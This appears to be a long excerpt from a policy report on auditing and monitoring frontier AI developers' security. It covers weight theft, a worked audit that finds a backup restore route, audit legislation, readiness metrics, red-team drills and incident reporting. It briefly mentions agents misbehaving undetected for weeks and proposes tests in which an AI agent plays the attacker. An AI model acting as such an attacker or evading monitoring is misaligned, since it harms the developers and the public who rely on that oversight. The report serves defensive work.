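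| | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad and continuous | Whatever the contract or the law provides |
| Secrecy | Fewer people outside the company learn its weaknesses | Another organisation holds sensitive material |
| Independence | The company pays their salaries and controls their careers | Stronger, although the company often pays here too |
| Timing | Can review a change within days | Usually periodic |
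| Main audience | The board | Regulators, customers, insurers and the public |

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed model because the internal head can handle the most sensitive material and give specialists only what they need, while the specialists add skill and credibility. They base this on auditing standards and have no trial at an AI company to cite, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work in a firm with a powerful founder.

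Timing may be the best reason to have an internal team. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models are released about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss two or three releases. The internal team could test all year, and the outside auditor could repeat a sample of its tests and test the most serious claims herself. She should also ask for every internal finding that managers rejected. If there are none, the internal team may be excellent, or it may have learned not to report problems that managers don't want to hear about.

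### One claim, tested five ways

The example developer claims that no single employee can copy the weights. The auditor starts with the wording. "Employee" leaves out contractors, the cloud operator's administrators and AI agents, and "the weights" might mean only the released model. She and the developer agree on a version that evidence could clearly disprove: no one person or AI agent can move a usable copy of any covered checkpoint out of the weight store without a second person's approval.

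The auditor first reads the documents. The policy requires two approvals for every copy, and the head of security signed it in March. The documents show what managers wanted, but engineers may have built something else, or changed the system since.

Next she exports the weight store's settings herself, because a screenshot could be old or edited. The two-person rule is on, and 18 people can request a copy, within the limit of 20. Someone could have switched the rule on the night before, so she asks for the history of changes. The settings also don't show whether other systems can read the same files.

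The access log lists 2,000 copies in the past year, mostly to load servers that answer customers. She picks 60 at random, and each has two approvals. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten of the 2,000 copies had no second approval, a random sample of 60 would miss all ten about 74 per cent of the time:

(1 − 60/2,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

Sampling can show whether a rule usually holds, but it can miss a single unapproved copy, which is all a thief needs. The auditor therefore has a script match all 2,000 copies to their approvals, and every one matches. The log covers only the copies the store recorded, so she compares it with the network switches' count of the data that left the store. She finds that every Sunday night, about two terabytes more went out than the log accounts for.

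The auditor asks an operations engineer about the Sunday traffic. She chose him from the staff list herself so that managers couldn't pick someone for her, and his boss isn't in the room. He says the traffic is the backup, and that he has sometimes restored a checkpoint from it for a researcher in a hurry, because approvals are slow. He could be misremembering or exaggerating, and a colleague with more to lose might have only recited the policy, so she treats his account as a lead to test.

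The last step is a live attempt, under rules that both sides sign beforehand:

- The target is a dummy checkpoint, two terabytes of random numbers with the same permissions and backups as a real one.
- The tester gets an ordinary operations engineer's account for two weeks.
- The head of security and one board member know about the test, but the staff on duty do not.
- The cloud operator consents in writing.
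- The tester may not touch real weights, bribe or threaten anyone, or disturb a training run.
- Either side can stop the test at any hour, and the tester must report a working route within an hour of finding it.

The tester requests a copy of the dummy from the store and is denied. He then uses one account to restore it from Sunday's backup to a research server, which shows that the claim is false. The restore takes about half an hour at a gigabyte a second.

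If he had failed, the result would have been weak evidence of security, as with any penetration test. If engineers had forgotten to include the dummy in the backup, the attempt could also have misled her, because he would have found this route closed when it was open for real checkpoints. His success doesn't prove that he could have got the copy out of the building, because the company's cap on outgoing data might still have stopped him.

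### Ratings, reports and repairs

The cap is likely to start an argument about how serious the finding is. The company will say that a thief would still have been stuck with two terabytes inside the building. That deserves some weight, but the layers are supposed to be independent, so the auditor shouldn't let one working layer excuse a broken one. She could use a scale like this, with illustrative deadlines:

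| Rating | Meaning | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agreed attacker could cause severe harm now | Stop the activity or fix it within days |
| High | Only one other layer prevents severe harm | 30 days |
| Medium | Several layers remain, or the harm would be moderate | Three months |
| Low | A small departure from the standard | Next review |

The backup route is high. It would become critical if the testers also got past the cap.

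Regulators and customers often want a single verdict because they can act on it without reading every finding. But a single verdict can hide a fatal weakness behind many good results. The auditor can still give a single verdict, provided that the company fails if any critical finding in the top tier is unresolved, however well it does elsewhere.

The board and any regulator should get the full report, and the public should get a summary. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and fix problems before publication, but not steer the conclusions. Fixing problems first is sensible because publishing an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers. But the summary should still mention serious problems that the company has fixed, or every audit will look clean. It might read: "Until 20 September, one operations engineer could restore a covered checkpoint without a second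 approval. The auditor retested the repair on 4 October and found no way round it. She did not test the cloud operator's staff." The summary should also list the changes that would make its conclusion out of date, such as a new backup system.

Before anyone repairs the backup route, the company should search old restoration records for signs that someone has already used it.

Under the House draft, the developer would report on the audit within 30 days and include the auditor's signed opinion on whether its planned repairs were adequate. Within another 14 days, it would send the auditor a written description of what it had done. That is quick, but a written description doesn't show that the repairs work. For serious findings, the auditor should repeat the original attack and try variations, such as restoring the checkpoint with a different account. The same auditor can do this fastest, but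 for a critical finding it is worth waiting for a new one, who may notice what the first missed.

### Who can order an audit

Under the House draft sponsored by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organisations". Each large developer would hire one and undergo an audit every six months. The audit would cover how well the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification, but the draft doesn't require it to cover how fast the company could recover from an outage. A developer that broke the audit rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

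The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills and introduced the audit rules in July as the FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter amuse on X, describes the bill's two kinds of audit. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Only the very largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

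King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports licensed verifiers because the bill can then leave technical standards out of the statute and let methods change. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review and has said that outside audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X. Government reviewers would have better access to intelligence about foreign hackers, but might struggle to hire as quickly as private firms. Security audits could combine the two, with private auditors testing the company and an agency telling the auditors which attacks to expect.

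The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is much looser. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that verifies them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

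The accord commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) address what models can do and whether they hack other systems, but don't mention theft of weights. A company could therefore keep its promise with an audit that doesn't cover the checkpoint store.

Embedded evaluators are another voluntary arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. An evaluator who is there every day will notice changes that a yearly visitor would miss, but may also come to think like the staff.

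Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models and, in some cases, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It doesn't need the company's consent, and it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are more useful for checking a model than for checking a building, for which the Commission would depend largely on what the company sends.

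| Scheme | Who examines the developer | Can anyone compel it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois frontier-safety law | Outside auditor, every year | Yes | Audits start in 2028; a federal law could displace them |
| California auditor registry (AB 1405) | Auditors who enrol with a state agency | It regulates auditors, and doesn't itself order audits | Proposed in a 2025 bill |
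| House draft, now the FRONTIER Act | Outside auditors, with licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Yes, if it passes | In committee |
| White House accord | An auditor each company chooses | No | Signed; no common standard |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working in the company | No | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or its experts | Yes | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

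The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte said in November that Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead with her stricter version without Obernolte. For at least the next year, most security audits of American developers will probably be voluntary.

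### What other industries' rules suggest

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compares seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that a system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failure. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more frequent. It also recommends matching the requirements to each company's risk and resources, and consulting the companies when writing the rules.

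They then sketched four models for AI. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Model | How it works | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress requires high-risk developers to meet a standard; inspectors and government testers check | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must pass to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
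| Industry certification | Companies write the standard, and outside assessors check members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures and can get intelligence, testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers had no AI scheme of this kind to measure, so the table is best read as informed reasoning from other industries. That reasoning is fairly convincing about voluntary schemes. They have to keep their requirements mild enough for companies to join, and the measures that would stop a foreign intelligence service are the ones companies most want to avoid.

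The White House accord has a form of verification but lacks the other three things the researchers test for: a body in charge, common requirements and penalties. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to the government-enforced model. Its main weakness is that each developer would still write the framework that auditors check it against. Adding fixed minimum requirements, such as SL3 for the weights of the largest developers' models, would largely solve this.

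### Where audits go wrong

An auditor that gives a developer a failing result may lose it as a client. The House draft would require verifiers to report their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry, but the developer would still choose the verifier, and nothing in the draft stops it from switching to a more lenient one. On the other hand, this arrangement needs no public money, and companies give access faster to someone they hired. Brundage and colleagues want other payment models, and at AAL-3 they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. For example, the regulator could charge every developer a fee and assign the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that inspects the auditors' work and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

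Audits can also turn into box-ticking. A company that knows the checklist will fix what is on it and neglect what isn't, such as the backup route. The usual remedy is to let auditors choose their own methods, vary them each time and keep some of them secret. Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed verifiers, wants them to compete and to be accountable for real-world results. But verifiers may also compete by being lenient. The House draft would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. That threat is useful, but the penalty may come too late. The draft also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over such disasters. Firms may not do the work without this protection, but it makes regular inspection of the verifiers more important.

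A shortage of auditors would hurt small developers most, because they are least able to wait. The newsletter amuse on X describes a hypothetical market with three qualified firms and a nine-month queue. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to check every year whether there are enough assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting people for particular specialities and letting firms form joint teams. The shortage should be milder for security audits than for tests of dangerous capabilities. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to checking access controls, logs and incident response. A team might need only two or three people who know how training clusters work.

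The hardest problem to fix is the security of the audit's own files. By the end, the auditor has network diagrams, the names of everyone with access to the weights and a list of vulnerabilities the developer hasn't yet fixed. The auditor's firm may be much easier to break into than the developer. The House draft would exempt audit reports from freedom-of-information requests and require a secure way to submit them. But it would also require both the developer and the verifier to keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years, so a spy could steal them from either one.

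The detailed files would be safer in a sealed store at the developer's site that neither the developer nor the auditor could open alone. The auditor would take away only the files' hashes, so that she could later prove whether anyone had changed a file. Reopening an old audit would then be slower, and the developer could try to obstruct investigators, so the regulator should also hold a key. Wherever the files are kept, they belong on the developer's list of security-critical systems.

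## How to monitor readiness between audits

In October the auditor retested the example developer's repaired backup system and found no way around the repair. The company then added a second rented cluster in November, hired 40 researchers in December, and began allowing AI agents to launch training jobs in January. Her report still accurately describes the company's security in September, but any of these changes could have opened a new route to the weights.

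Small risks from individual changes add up quickly. If the company makes 20 changes a month to top-tier systems, and each has a 1 per cent chance of opening a route that nobody notices, the chance of at least one new route is about 18 per cent after a month and 91 per cent after a year. These inputs are invented, but developers do change fast. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for training doubles about every six months, and that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Attackers' methods change too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. Three months later it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

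Each audit takes weeks of interviews and document requests, and much of that burden falls on the engineers who fix security problems. Gomez and colleagues note that audits more than once a year are rarely documented, even in high-risk industries. They think yearly audits suit things that change slowly, such as board oversight, and would reserve quarterly ones for the highest-risk areas or the period after a serious incident. Between audits, the company needs a less burdensome way to check whether its defences still work.

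### Five measures of readiness

Readiness is what defenders can do during an attack. If an intruder uses an engineer's stolen account to copy the example developer's model, defenders first have to detect the copying. They then have to contain it, for example by cutting the server's outgoing connection, and revoke the intruder's access by cancelling the account and every key he created with it. If he altered anything, they also have to restore a clean version. If they contain the attack but forget to revoke his access, he may return an hour later through another server.

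Five measures cover most of this, and a company can make each of them look better than it should.

| Measure | Definition | How a company could flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight copies under logging | Copies whose every read and transfer reaches a central log, divided by all the copies an independent search finds | Count only the copies on its own register |
| Time to detect | From the attacker's first unauthorised action until a responder recognises a possible attack | Start the clock at the first alert, hold drills only in office hours, or leave missed attacks out of the average |
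| Time to cut access | From detection until no account, key or connection the attacker held still works | Stop the clock when someone disables the account, although open sessions keep running |
| Age of unpatched critical flaws | Days since a fix came out for the oldest unrepaired critical flaw on a top-tier system | Relabel the flaw as less serious, record it as an accepted risk, or leave the machine out of the scan |
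| Clean restores | Share of attempts in which staff restore a randomly chosen checkpoint at least a month old, verify its signature and resume training within three days | Practise on one familiar checkpoint while the login system and network are working normally |

Summary figures can hide the failures that matter most. If a company has logging on 39 of its 40 copies of the model weights, it can report 97.5 per cent coverage, but a thief needs only the unlogged copy. The company should therefore list every exception by name. If defenders notice nine test attacks within an hour and never notice the tenth, the average detection time is still at most an hour because it leaves out the missed attack. The company should report the share of attacks missed alongside the average.

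Someone outside the security team should choose the drill times and the checkpoints to restore. The company should also keep the raw timestamps so the auditor can recalculate the figures. Even accurately reported figures have gaps. For example, the age of unpatched flaws leaves out zero-days, for which no fix exists.

### How much gets out during the response

The first calculation combines two of the measures with the cap on outgoing data:

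data lost = outgoing speed × (time to detect + time to cut access)

Suppose the cap is 10 megabits a second, and defenders take 24 hours to detect a theft and four more to cut the thief's access. The thief has 28 hours, enough to take 126 gigabytes. That is about 6 per cent of the full two-terabyte model, but 25 per cent of its 4-bit copy.

A thief with a quarter of the files may not be able to run the model at all, but he may come back for more. If defenders stop him after 28 hours on four separate occasions, he will have 504 gigabytes, slightly more than the whole 4-bit copy. Defenders should add up the data that has left over several months and assume that separate thefts could belong to the same campaign.

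The company can also work backwards from the largest loss it would accept to a target response time. If it wants to lose no more than 5 per cent of the 4-bit copy, or 25 gigabytes, defenders have about five and a half hours in total. A cap of 100 kilobits a second would give them more than three weeks. Lowering the cap is probably easier than making people respond a hundred times faster, at least for clusters that don't serve customers.

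Detection can also take far longer than a day. In 2026, OpenAI took almost eight weeks after first seeing agents misbehave to discover the wider activity. At 10 megabits a second, eight weeks is long enough to copy the example developer's full model three times.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Faster detection usually means more alarms. If the example developer's systems log ten million events a day and the detection software wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of them, defenders get 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 21 people an eight-hour shift.

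Real attacks are easy to miss among so many alarms. Suppose an intruder causes ten suspicious events in a day and the software catches nine of them. Even on that day, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. After weeks of only false alarms, a tired analyst could easily dismiss the nine real ones.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only when two different detectors flag the same event. If their errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 1,000 a day to one every ten days. But the system would also catch fewer hostile events, only 81 per cent if each detector catches 90 per cent. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because a routine software update can trigger both detectors, so false alarms will fall by less.

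Decoys are a better source of alarms. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a dummy checkpoint with a tempting name, so almost any access to it justifies calling security staff immediately, even at night. But an attacker who knows exactly which file he wants will avoid the decoy, and an insider may know it is fake.

A company can cut the number of alarms by making its detectors less sensitive, so anyone who reviews the alarm count should also ask how many test attacks the detectors catch at the same settings.

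### What twenty successful drills prove

If defenders catch all 20 test attacks in a year, their managers may conclude that they hardly ever miss one. But defenders who miss 14 per cent of attacks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching 20 in a row:

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

If defenders catch the attack in all of 20 drills, the company can rule out only miss rates above about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, it needs 59 drills without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, or 93 drills with one miss. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, it needs 299 drills without a miss.

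At one drill a week, 59 drills would take more than a year, and by then the early results would reflect an older cluster and a different team. The company can avoid this delay by automating simple drills. A script could try to copy a dummy file through a random route several times a day, at random hours, and record whether anyone reacts.

The calculation also assumes that the drills are a random sample of the attacks the company will face. Catching fifty-nine attempts to copy a file from the same server shows only that defenders can spot that trick. A drill that imitates a spy who moves slowly and uses a real employee's account is a much harder test, and the company can't run it every day. The company needs many cheap drills to check that basic detection still works, and a few expensive ones to find out how defenders cope with a skilled attacker.

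### NIST's method for continuous monitoring

NIST's 2011 guidance for US federal agencies, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-137), describes how an organisation can stay aware of its weaknesses and attackers well enough to make decisions about risk. NIST uses "continuous" loosely, explaining that tools always collect data at intervals, which should be short enough to support those decisions.

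The method has six steps, which the example developer could apply to the thief in the first calculation:

1. Define a strategy. The board decides that the company must never lose more than 25 gigabytes of model weights to one thief.
2. Establish the measures and how often to take them. The security team turns the board's limit into a response time of five and a half hours and schedules a drill every week.
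3. Collect the data. Testers record when each dummy theft starts and when their access stops working.
4. Analyse and report. The response takes nine hours on average, mostly because keys issued to AI agents stay valid overnight.
5. Respond. Engineers shorten the life of those keys to one hour.
6. Review the programme. Three months later the team checks whether the limit still makes sense for the newest model.

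NIST thinks a plan for acting on the data matters at least as much as collecting it. So each measure needs a limit and a named person who must act when a result exceeds it.

How often to check a control depends partly on how often it changes. In NIST's account management example, the list of account types rarely changes, so an organisation can check it rarely, but people leave often, so it should check more frequently that their accounts no longer work. NIST would also check more often on high-impact systems, on equipment that other defences depend on, such as the log server, and on known weaknesses until someone repairs them. The example developer might check permissions on the weight store every hour and firmware versions every day, but could leave months between checks of staff screening.

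NIST also warns that measuring a system whose controls nobody has tested is like using "a broken or uncalibrated scale". If the example developer's new cluster never sends its records to the log server, the dashboard will show no suspicious transfers from it. The developer can detect this by creating a harmless event on each machine every day and confirming that it reaches the log. Readiness monitoring thus depends on the audit to establish that the controls behind the figures work.

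SP 800-137 sets no pass mark, and each organisation chooses its own measures and limits. This works for an agency overseen by an inspector, but a developer could choose limits it already meets, so the auditor should approve them in advance. The auditor can also assess the monitoring programme itself using a companion guide, SP 800-137A. NIST's *Assessing Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) Programs* introduces this guide.

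### How European regulators test banks

Finance offers the best model for the few expensive drills. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial companies must undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. The duty applies to significant institutions, and national authorities such as Denmark's central bank decide which ones must take part, as Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* explains. The European Central Bank (ECB) is responsible for the largest banks.

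"Threat-led" means that the testers copy the methods of attackers who are likely to target that particular company. The usual procedure is TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red-teaming. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how a test runs:

1. A small control team inside the company plans the test with the authority. The company's defenders don't know about it.
2. A threat-intelligence firm works out who would attack the company and how, and drafts scenarios.
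3. Testers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks and try to reach agreed targets, known as flags.
4. The testers report within four weeks of finishing. The defenders then have until the tenth week to match what they noticed against what the testers did.
5. Both teams replay the attack together, and the company writes a summary and a repair plan.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, but must record doing so. This makes good use of a limited test, since a real attacker would have more time and fewer scruples. But readers of the results have to remember that the testers didn't break through that layer without help.

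Companies don't pass or fail the ECB's test. The ECB wants them to learn from it, and a company penalized for every weakness would have a reason to choose easy targets. A regulator could still act if a company doesn't carry out its repair plan.

Individual results are confidential, but the Bank of England publishes combined findings from a similar British scheme called CBEST. *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Some firms had poorly tuned alarms and were weak at detecting data leaving their systems. Testers also found passwords in spreadsheets, helpdesks that barely checked who was calling, and development systems that were not separated from live ones.

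The figure of 469 includes only successes, so we can't calculate a detection rate from it, and 13 selected firms can't represent a whole industry. But these firms are closely regulated and have large security budgets, so an AI developer that has never taken such a test will probably do no better at first.

The report also gives a reason to distrust self-assessment. The firms rated their own threat-intelligence work above target in every area, and most considered its day-to-day operations their strongest point. Threat intelligence and detection are different skills, so these high scores don't contradict the detection results, but they clearly didn't mean that a firm would notice an intruder.

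### What to change for a training cluster

The ECB designed TIBER-EU so that other sectors can use it, but a developer would have to adapt it in several ways.

The biggest difficulty is testing on live systems. The ECB acknowledges that a test can crash a system or damage data. At the example developer, a crash would waste $40,000 an hour, and unnoticed damage to a training run could cost far more. The testers should use dummy weights. To test for sabotage, they should write a harmless marker file where they could have changed the training data, then stop. If the company wants to see what happens next, it can let them poison a small, disposable run kept separate from the real one.

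If a developer rents its cluster, the cloud operator's staff are also among the defenders. One or two of the operator's managers should join the control team and make sure the testers stay away from other customers' systems. The ECB already allows joint tests where several companies share significant infrastructure.

TIBER-EU's scenarios imitate human attackers. A developer should add one in which its own AI agent is the attacker, played by a tester with an agent's credentials and permissions. The developer must also keep the test plan off any system that its AI tools can search. Otherwise, an assistant that helps the defenders sort alarms might find the plan and mention it to them.

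TIBER-EU concentrates on protection, detection and response, so the developer's exercise should also test recovery. Danish authorities recently ran a stress test of recovery with 11 large financial organisations, based on a fictional attack that corrupted their data. According to GRC Report's *Danish Cyber Stress Test Spurs New Financial Sector Resilience Measures*, the organisations had to regain confidence in the data as well as restart the servers. A developer faces the same problem after a suspected poisoning. It may have 540 checkpoints and not know which was the last clean one, so the exercise should require staff to choose one and justify the choice.

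Three years between tests is too long for a company that may replace its main cluster in that time. One full test a year is more reasonable, with another before a new cluster holds its first top-tier model. Each test will disrupt work because it takes at least 12 weeks of attacks and 10 weeks of reports and replays. Afterward, the company also has to remove every tool the testers left behind, change the passwords they obtained, and check that no backup contains their software.

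### When to call the auditor back

Some events change so much that monitoring isn't enough. NIST lists incidents, new information about threats and major changes to systems as reasons for an unscheduled assessment. Gomez and colleagues add unexpected gains in a model's abilities. For the example developer, the contract could name these triggers:

| Event | What the auditor examines | When |
|---|---|---|
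| A model reaches a new capability level in the company's framework | Every system that will hold it, against the stronger standard it now needs | Before training ends |
| Weights move to a new site or cloud operator | The new site and its links to the old one | Before real weights arrive |
| A person or AI agent gets unauthorised access to a top-tier system | The route, similar routes, and why defenders didn't stop it sooner | Within days |
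| A readiness measure misses its limit twice in a row | The controls behind that measure | Within a month |
| The company weakens its own security rules | Whatever the change would remove | Before the change takes effect |

The capability trigger needs the most planning. A rapid review of one area takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues, which is about half the average time between major model releases. If the auditor starts only when the finished model passes a dangerous-capability test, the weights may spend two months under the weaker standard. The company should run these tests on checkpoints during training and call the auditor as soon as a checkpoint comes close to the threshold.

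The triggers for calling in the auditor should depend on facts, not on the company's judgement that an incident was "serious", because the people judging may be the ones who would look bad. Broad triggers will sometimes mean that the auditor has to review a trivial mistake, such as an engineer opening the wrong folder, but the auditor can close a case like that in an afternoon.

An internal team can handle smaller changes. If every new employee or software update required a visit from the outside auditor, the visits would be constant, and the company's engineers would soon treat them as a formality.

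### Which incidents a developer must report

A company that discovers an attack may also have to report it to a government. Reporting duties differ by place and type of company, and Pentagon contractors have additional ones.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents", which include theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury | State Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
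| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents the act defines | A state office within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay; the Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
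| EU NIS2 directive | Cloud and data-centre providers, among others | Significant incidents | National authority or response team; a warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, a final report within a month of that |
| US critical-infrastructure reporting act (2022) | Companies that CISA's rule covers, once it takes effect | Substantial cyber incidents | CISA within 72 hours |
| US securities rule of 2023 | Listed companies | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | A public filing within four business days of deciding that the incident is material |

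Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the example developer's newest model and nobody gets hurt. California's act wouldn't require the company to report the theft. If the company has signed the European code and the code covers that model, it has five days to tell the AI Office. Its cloud operator may have to warn a European authority within a day if the attack also seriously disrupted the operator's services in Europe. A European regulator could therefore learn of the theft before any American agency does.

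Two bills in Congress would narrow this gap. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) explains that the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models and require them to state whether a company's own use of the model played a part. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would also cover models that never leave the company, including one that shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research. Neither bill was law by early December.

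These rules mostly concern harm that has already happened. IAPS also wants companies to share near misses with governments, which could send back declassified intelligence about the attackers. That would be very useful for readiness, because knowing about a blocked attack on one developer can help the others prepare. But companies will hesitate to volunteer embarrassing details that might reach a regulator, a newspaper or a court, so the law would have to protect what they share.

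### Whether governments should watch live

A government could connect directly to a developer's monitoring systems instead of relying on reports. It would see attacks within minutes and would not depend on figures that the company may have skewed in its own favour. An agency that monitored several developers could also recognise when the same foreign group was attacking two of them, which neither company could do alone.

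The feed would be a very attractive target, though, because it would show which machines exist, who administers them and which alarms defenders ignore. An intruder who could read it would know whether defenders had noticed the intrusion. If the agency stored every developer's feed in one place, a single break-in would expose them all.

It would also require an exception to the cap on outgoing data. At 500 bytes per event, ten million events a day come to five gigabytes, or about 460 kilobits a second, which is more than four times a cap of 100 kilobits a second. An intruder could try to hide pieces of the model in that traffic.

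Staff have reason to object as well. Detailed logs record when each person works, what they search for and whom they contact. A company needs some of this data to detect insider threats, but a government could use it to identify a whistleblower or single out employees from particular countries. European data-protection law would require a clear purpose and limits on collection. Heavy surveillance could also drive away the researchers and security engineers the company most needs.

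The Dutch central bank's TIBER team learns from companies' cyber tests without passing the results to the bank's own supervisors, according to *Rob Wassink (DNB) on cyber testing*, an interview from the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars. The team is not part of supervision, works in a separate room and refers to companies by code names such as Golden Goat. The tested companies report their results to the regulator themselves. This protects the companies' trust, but it relies on them to report honestly.

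A similar arrangement would suit frontier developers better than a live feed. Every week, the company would send a separate government team its five readiness measures, which take up a few kilobytes and name no employees. The raw logs would stay on site, and the company would send the team a hash of them each day so that the team could detect any later changes. The team could visit at short notice to recalculate the measures from the logs, and run its own surprise drills to see whether defenders react as quickly as the company claims.

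During a serious attack, giving the government live access becomes worth the risk, provided that the access covers only the affected systems, employees' names are replaced with codes where possible, and the access ends on a fixed date unless a senior official renews it. A foreign intelligence service may already be copying the model, and the government may know that service's methods better than the company does. The company and the government should agree on the technical connection beforehand and practise switching it on and off, because a link improvised during an attack could give the intruder another way to get data out.

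## How defence acquisition secures what it buys, and where frontier AI audits differ

As a customer, a defence ministry can write security requirements into its suppliers' contracts and refuse to pay a company that ignores them. The Pentagon has done this for decades, and several proposals would extend its methods to frontier AI. Some of those methods would transfer well, but others work only because the supplier needs the contract, and a frontier developer may not need one.

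### A missile programme, from plan to contract

Suppose the US Department of Defense orders a new anti-ship missile whose seeker, the part that finds the target, can tell a ship from a decoy.

The programme office starts by identifying critical program information, the parts of the weapon that give American forces a technical advantage and would lose their value if an adversary obtained them. For this missile, that might be the software that recognises decoys and the design of one sensor. The fuel tank would not qualify, because it resembles those on older missiles. If another programme uses the same software, both must protect it to a similar standard, since a spy would target the less protected one. The office also considers anti-tamper measures, such as memory that erases itself when someone opens the case, because an enemy may recover a missile that fails to explode.

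A separate exercise, criticality analysis, looks for parts whose failure or sabotage would ruin the mission. Engineers begin with what the missile has to do, work down to the functions it needs, and then find the chips and software that perform each function. They assign each one a level:

| Level | Effect of failure or sabotage | Example on the missile |
|---|---|---|
| I | The mission fails | Guidance computer |
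| II | The missile performs unacceptably badly | Radio link that updates the target's position |
| III | Performance falls, but acceptably | One of two identical temperature sensors |
| IV | Little or no effect | Recorder for practice flights |

The maintenance port is also rated level I, because anyone who can plug into it can load new software into the guidance computer. For the most critical parts, the programme asks defence intelligence analysts what they know about the suppliers.

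The two exercises produce different lists. An ordinary commercial chip in the guidance computer isn't secret, since any adversary can buy one, but a tampered chip could make every missile miss. At the example developer, the archived checkpoints need secrecy, like the decoy software, and the server that distributes software packages needs protection from tampering, like the chip. A company that listed only what a thief would want would leave out systems like that server.

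The office combines the results in a program protection plan, which sets out the critical information and parts, the threats to them, the countermeasures and who is responsible for each. The senior official who decides whether the programme can move to its next stage also approves the plan, and the office updates it for as long as the missile is in service. But the manufacturer has to follow only the measures written into the contract, so the office has to decide on most countermeasures before it signs. Deciding early also avoids redesign, since adding an anti-tamper feature to a finished circuit board can mean designing a new board.

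### Certifying the contractor

The manufacturer and its suppliers hold drawings and software on their own computers. Since the end of 2017, a standard contract clause has required contractors with sensitive but unclassified defence information to meet the 110 requirements in NIST's SP 800-171. At first, contractors mostly attested to their own compliance, and a 2019 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that they were not meeting the requirements consistently. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds checks at three levels.

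| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic ones | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information, such as technical drawings | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The company itself in some cases, otherwise an authorised private firm, every three years |
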